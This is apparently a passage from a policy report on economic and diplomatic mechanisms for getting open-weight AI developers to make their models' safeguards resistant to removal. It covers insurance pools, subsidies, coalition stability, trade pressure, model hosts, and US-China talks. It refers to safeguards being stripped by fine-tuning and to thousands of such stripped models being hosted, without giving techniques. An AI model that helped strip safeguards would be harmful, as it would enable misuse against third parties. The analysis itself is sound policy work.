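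Since the 1970s, the nuclear industry has provided a second layer of coverage. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, about $500 million today, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Each utility therefore has a direct financial stake in how well its competitors run their plants.

Open-weight developers could set up a similar fund. It would be especially useful for hard-to-trace harm, because a victim would only have to show that some member's model was involved. The fund would apply the equal-share rule from the first example, in which each developer pays a fifth. But the nuclear scheme depended on a government that could refuse to license uninsured operators, and nobody needs a licence to publish a model. Critics have also long called the cap a subsidy, since victims or taxpayers would bear any losses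 above it.

| | Boilers | Nuclear reactors | Stripped open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the loss | Mainly the owner and its workers | The owner and the public | Mainly strangers |
| Finding the source | Easy | Easy | Often difficult |
| When insurers can usefully inspect | Every year | Every year | Before release |
| What the law did | Required inspections, decades later | Fixed liability, required insurance, capped the total | Little in the US, unclear in the EU |

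### Paying developers to protect their models

A government can also pay for tamper resistance directly. This doesn't require a victim, a lawsuit or a solvent defendant, and it can reach developers that a court can't. In the pure-externality example, each developer loses $1.5 million if everyone invests, so a payment slightly above that makes investing worthwhile for a developer that trusts the others to invest. A payment of $2.1 million makes it worthwhile whatever the others do. Paying all five developers that amount would cost $10.5 million and prevent $50 million of harm. But if only four accept and attackers can all switch to the fifth developer's model, the government spends $8.4 million without preventing any harm. It could promise to pay only if all five qualify, but each developer would then have to rely on the others again.

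Hedlin's September 2026 article proposes an advance market commitment for American open-weight models. This is a promise to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets set criteria. Hedlin wants the criteria to cover both performance and safety, with payment only on delivery and no government stake in the companies. He thinks it would cost tens of billions of dollars.

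The best-known precedent is the $1.5 billion that several governments and the Gates Foundation committed in 2009 to vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of child deaths in poor countries. Manufacturers had to meet a published specification and agree to a low long-term price. They supplied the vaccines, and dozens of countries have used them. The first vaccines were already far along in development, so the money probably did more to expand production than to encourage invention. Expanding the use of existing methods could be enough for tamper resistance too, because developers could already adopt the published filters.

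Protecting forty large models a year would cost about $47 million on the earlier rough estimate, which is less than half a percent of Hedlin's $10 billion. Most of the money would therefore reward capability. A government eager for strong American models might be reluctant to reject one for weak safeguards, so it would help to make the safety payment separate and let an independent tester decide which models qualify.

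The government could also delay part of the payment. For example, it could pay the developer half when the model is published and the rest after a year, provided nobody has shown that they can remove the model's safeguards for less than an agreed amount. Outside researchers would have a year to try, and the developer would have good reason to build safeguards that last. This arrangement would miss anyone who removes the safeguards secretly, but a test before release can miss the same weakness.

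Hedlin's commitment would leave out Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open-weight models. He expects American safety methods to spread to them, much as the US once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing a method makes it easier to adopt, but a developer that gains nothing from tamper resistance might still not use it. A payment open to developers in every country would be more effective against displacement but much harder to get through Congress.

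He also proposes that government agencies prefer secure and capable American open-weight models, particularly where they need to customise a model or run it themselves. He would build on the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a Department of Energy programme that promotes such models. Public buyers have helped a safety feature spread before. In the mid-1980s the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with airbags, when almost no carmaker offered them.

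Suppose tamper resistance makes a developer ten percentage points more likely to win a $100 million contract on which it would earn 20%. That adds $2 million in expected profit, which equals the whole cost of investing in the example. But an agency can download an open-weight model without paying its developer, so the preference has to apply to contracts for hosting, support or customisation. It also has to name tamper resistance explicitly. Airbags in government Fords protected the government's own drivers, but tamper resistance doesn't protect the agency that pays for it, so "secure" in a tender could easily come to mean only that the model resists hijacking.

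## Developers who stay outside an agreement

An agreement among AI developers binds only those who join it. Suppose four developers each spend $2 million on tamper resistance and a fifth, whose model is just as capable, spends nothing. Attackers who are willing to switch models will download the fifth developer's, so the other four will have spent $8 million to stop only the attackers who don't switch. A holdout weakens the agreement this much only if its model is capable enough, so one that is a year behind would make little difference to the attacks that require the most capability.

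### Why agreements tend to stay small

The economist Scott Barrett studied the same problem in pollution treaties. No world government can force a country to sign a treaty, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) he asked which treaties countries would join and stay in out of self-interest alone. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that such agreements usually either have few members or achieve little more than the countries would have achieved separately.

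A simplified version of his model fits the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer that invests brings $0.8 million to each of the five. If investing costs $2 million, at least three developers must invest for each of them to gain, because each then receives $2.4 million. None of the three wants to leave, since the other two would then stop investing. But a fourth developer would rather stay outside, as with the contract that needed three signatures. The table repeats the calculation for other costs.

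| Cost to each member | Stable number of members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain for all five | Total if all five invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 | $0.6 million | $1.6 million | $6 million | $15 million |
| $2 million | 3 | $0.4 million | $2.4 million | $6 million | $10 million |
| $3 million | 4 | $0.2 million | $3.2 million | $4 million | $5 million |
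| $3.9 million | 5 | $0.1 million | Nobody outside | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

A developer outside the agreement is always better off than a member by exactly the amount the member spends on tamper resistance, so joining becomes less attractive as that cost rises. The agreement still grows as the cost rises, but only because more members are needed before any of them breaks even. When the cost is high enough that all five developers join, they are barely better off than they would be without an agreement.

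A contract that takes effect only if all five developers sign may not stop one from staying out. If one refuses, the other four can each gain $1.2 million by signing a new contract without it, and the fifth can foresee this and refuse. A threat to let a contract lapse unless the fifth joins has the same weakness.

Under a pure weakest link, the threat is real because four developers gain nothing without the fifth. The holdout in that case is a developer that would lose by joining, and the others may be able to pay it to join. In the earlier example, where the fifth developer gained only half as much as each of the others, the other four could easily afford this when investing cost each developer $2 million. They couldn't if it cost more than $2.7 million each, because the five together would spend more than they gained.

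Staying outside an agreement can be even more tempting if outsiders gain the members' customers. Suppose protection drives away customers worth $0.5 million from each member, and these customers all move to developers outside the agreement. If only one developer is a member, the other four share $0.5 million. If four are members, the remaining developer collects the full $2 million, so the developer whose participation matters most also gains the most by staying out.

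### Sharing methods with rivals

Members can try to lower a holdout's costs by giving it their methods. If the fifth developer's cost falls from $2 million to $1.4 million, it gains by joining and nobody has to pay it. Hedlin compares this to the US sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

In the early 1960s the US began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. American officials kept the designs secret but described the locks in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US paid for secure containers, safer rail cars and better-guarded storage in Russia, but it reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with weapon locks in the 1990s. Most of the cooperation with Russia ended around 2014, as relations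 broke down.

Soviet leaders had strong reasons of their own to prevent an accident or a rogue launch, so they mainly needed the means to do it. But a developer that gains $0.5 million from tamper resistance won't adopt it until the cost falls below $0.5 million, and giving it the methods for free won't bring back customers who dislike the resulting model.

Much of the research is also public already, including the *Deep Ignorance* filter. It would be more useful to share tools that every developer still lacks, such as a good hacking filter. Developing such tools takes a lot of computing power, and Hedlin cites an estimate that the US hosts 75% of the world's. Sharing seems well worthwhile because it requires so little, but it will mainly win over developers that were nearly willing to join.

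### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful environmental treaty, also made staying outside expensive. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect in 1989, after countries responsible for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals had joined.

The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A non-member was exempt if it showed that it met the treaty's limits. From 1990, richer members paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' extra costs, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards.

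By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers, and a UN assessment expects the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by around 2066. Barrett credits the high membership largely to the trade restrictions, which members hardly ever had to use. It also helped that substitutes turned out to be cheaper than manufacturers had feared, and that the US government estimated the country would gain by cutting CFCs even if no other country did.

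Trade restrictions work because the penalty for staying outside grows with the number of members. In the prisoner's dilemma, joining a group that already invests costs a developer a net $1.2 million. Suppose each member's refusal to deal with an outsider costs that outsider $0.5 million. With two members, the penalty is $1 million, so outsiders stay out. With three, it is $1.5 million, so one outsider joins, and then the last one does too.

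An outside developer's open-weight model would be harder to block than a refrigerator at the border, because anyone can copy the model's files. Blocking downloads would also cost the developer little directly, since it earns nothing from free downloads. Products made with the model would be even harder to restrict. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning imports of electronics that factories had cleaned with CFCs, but gave up because the finished goods contained no trace of the chemicals. Software written with an outside developer's model would pose much the same problem.

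Members of an agreement could still restrict what a holdout sells. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the technology around them. A country could keep a holdout's paid services out of its market or refuse to sell it chips. Companies that did this together would risk an antitrust case, so governments would have to impose the restrictions.

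The US already restricts dealings with Chinese AI companies, but not in a way that rewards better safeguards. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected in July that Washington would protect investment in American models by putting some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. A developer can't get off such a list by making its model's safeguards harder to remove, whereas the Montreal restrictions ended as soon as a country complied. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. A restriction that was lifted once a developer improved its safeguards would still risk retaliation.

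Monitoring might be easier than it was for CFCs, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test how well it is protected, while detecting CFC emissions required sampling the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down and emissions fell. A similar crackdown on a developer would come too late for the weights it had already released, because it can't take them back the way a factory can stop emitting.

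### The sites that host models

Most people find open-weight models through a few websites, which could refuse models that fail a tampering test. Hugging Face is by far the most important. More than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

Hugging Face's rules already prohibit content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Hugging Face can remove such content and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* adds that before uploading anything, users must take steps to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. These rules leave a gap for models without safeguards, because the publisher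 of a model that may help with hacking can say that it was designed for general use.

Stokel-Walker reported in the AI publication Transformer that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Hugging Face took down one that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others were still available in November. They make up only about 0.2% of the models on the site, and the count doesn't show how many are capable enough to matter, but people can find them with a simple search.

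Enforcement has also been weak in other areas. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face. Seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request.

A host could easily remove the labelled copies, but publishers could then stop labelling them. The host could do more good by acting earlier, either holding back a new model until an independent tester had measured its stripping cost or displaying the result next to the download button. Either step would put some pressure on a holdout that wants other developers to build on its model.

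Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face complicates any effort to have the site turn away developers that refuse to protect their models. The companies agreed on the sale in September 2026. Nvidia still aims to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the site will continue to support open-weight models "from every model builder". That promise is reassuring for competition, but hard to reconcile with excluding those developers.

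The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia has open-weight models of its own, so if it owned Hugging Face and rejected a competitor's model as unsafe, the competitor could reasonably suspect its motives. A published rule and an outside tester would therefore matter even more than they do now.

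Determined users can also get models elsewhere. Alibaba runs a similar site in China, developers can publish on their own websites, and one peer-to-peer mirror already advertises copies of open models that nobody can take down. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, as with guns. It adds that people run models on servers rented from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which American law can reach.

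Cloud companies have the most control over the largest models, which few people can run at home. A cloud company could refuse to run a copy known to lack safeguards, though it would have to inspect what its customers load onto its machines. If a model is small enough to run on a laptop, neither the website hosting it nor a cloud company has much control after the first copies are downloaded. Hosts therefore seem most useful against casual misuse of any model and against wider misuse of very large ones.

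### What Chinese developers and regulators have promised

An agreement without Chinese developers would leave attackers plenty of strong models to choose from. At least one of these developers has been willing to make safety commitments. In May 2024 Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. Each signatory, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Mistral, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable.

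That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, a body with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. The commitments set no minimum for tamper resistance, so a company can keep them and still publish a model whose safeguards are easy to remove.

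Some Chinese developers discuss tampering openly. In its paper on the R1 model, published in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledges that others can compromise a public model's safety protections by fine-tuning it. Z.ai's risk framework goes further and treats tampering tests as necessary before release.

Chinese regulators have recognised the problem too. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, warns that flaws in an open-source model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can use such models to train malicious ones. The framework is not binding. The government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, from July 2025, promotes open-source development but also calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities.

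China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say they focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't address what someone in another country does with a downloaded copy.

These documents suggest that Chinese developers could accept a shared tampering test, especially if Chinese institutions helped write it. They are less likely to accept a rule that looks like an attempt to hold them back. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a state-media article, reports calls for cooperation at a Chinese technology conference that November. It notes that days earlier the US had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, although Microsoft was offering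 a DeepSeek model to its customers.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments could reach an agreement with far fewer signatures than companies could. Six of the eleven developers in the table near the start of this report are American and four are Chinese, so an agreement between the two countries would cover all but Mistral, which EU law already covers. If each party is 90% likely to agree, the chance that all of them do is 73% for three governments and 31% for eleven companies.

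Governments also have a reason to care about harm that companies can ignore. In the pure externality case, five developers spend a total of $10 million and spare outsiders $50 million of harm. Suppose three of the developers are American and two are Chinese, and a fifth of the harm falls on each country. Leaving aside the developers' own small benefits, the US would pay $6 million and China $4 million, and each would avoid $10 million of harm. Under a weakest link, each government would want to act if it expected the other to, so a pure externality among companies can be an assurance game between governments.

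The United States and China began to discuss AI formally in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on their first AI dialogue in September. After a summit that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*) and to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

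Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US government said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work.

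None of the reported agreements mentions open weights. The incident channel might let one government warn the other about an attack that used a model stripped of its safeguards, but the model would already be public by then. The governments also have other priorities that compete with the talks. BigGo Finance notes that the US tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

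Hedlin argues that the US and China could reach a deal more easily if both had leading open-weight models, because their commitments would then be comparable. If the US proposed rules for open models but had none good enough for the rules to cover, China might see the proposal as an excuse to hold back Chinese industry. Recent models from Meta and Amazon have made this less of a problem.

Another reason for optimism is that each government could verify compliance without sending inspectors, by downloading and testing the other country's models. Testing released models wouldn't prevent a first breach, but it would make repeated breaches hard to hide. To test models before release, the countries would have to trust each other's testers or agree on a neutral one.

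The Chinese government could also reduce the number of holdouts without an agreement. Uren reports that in July it was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could keep the strongest Chinese models from attackers abroad, but also from other users there. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3's weights in August.

### Could an agreement make things worse?

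Many supporters of open weights worry that restrictions on careful developers will help careless ones. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that the industry's July letter asked Washington to avoid restrictions that "drive innovation overseas". If an agreement makes its members' models weaker, slower to release or more expensive, their customers may move to a developer outside it, which can spend the extra revenue on better models. Hedlin fears that China might spread more dangerous models around the world if the US abandoned open weights.

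An agreement could increase total misuse if enough users moved from its members' models to those of a developer outside it. Suppose the members' safeguards halve misuse of their own models, and consider only misusers who don't change models to get around a safeguard. If the outside developer's model leads to no more misuse per user than the members' models did before the agreement, the agreement reduces total misuse as long as the members keep some of their users. If the outside developer's model leads to twice that much misuse per user, the agreement increases total misuse once the members lose more than a third of their users.

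A biology filter is unlikely to drive away a third of a developer's users, but a crude hacking filter might. The objection is therefore a good reason to start with biology. It is also a stronger argument against banning the publication of weights than against requiring members to protect the weights they publish, because a ban would leave members with no open-weight users at all.

In a related argument, Gomes says that restricting access to models without offering an approved alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and tools their employers can't see. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Pairing restrictions with subsidised access to monitored systems would, he thinks, keep more people under oversight, though not those determined to avoid it. He would prefer instead to leave weights open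 and build safeguards into the hardware that runs the models.

Defenders could also lose access to capable models, a problem Hugging Face had after its break-in. The July letter, in the copy published by Microsoft (2026), argues that defenders need comparably capable models when attackers use advanced AI. If members cut hacking knowledge from their open models, both attackers and defenders can still download the holdout's model. But defenders follow rules that attackers ignore. For example, American civilian agencies are not allowed to use DeepSeek's products.

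Members could run full versions of their models on their own servers and give approved defenders access. That would suit a large security firm better than a small hospital, which might not get approval before an attack and might not be allowed to send its data outside. An agreement on hacking would therefore need a fast way to approve users like the hospital, and probably a version they could run on their own machines under contract. Each copy could leak, so members would have to limit how many organisations received one.
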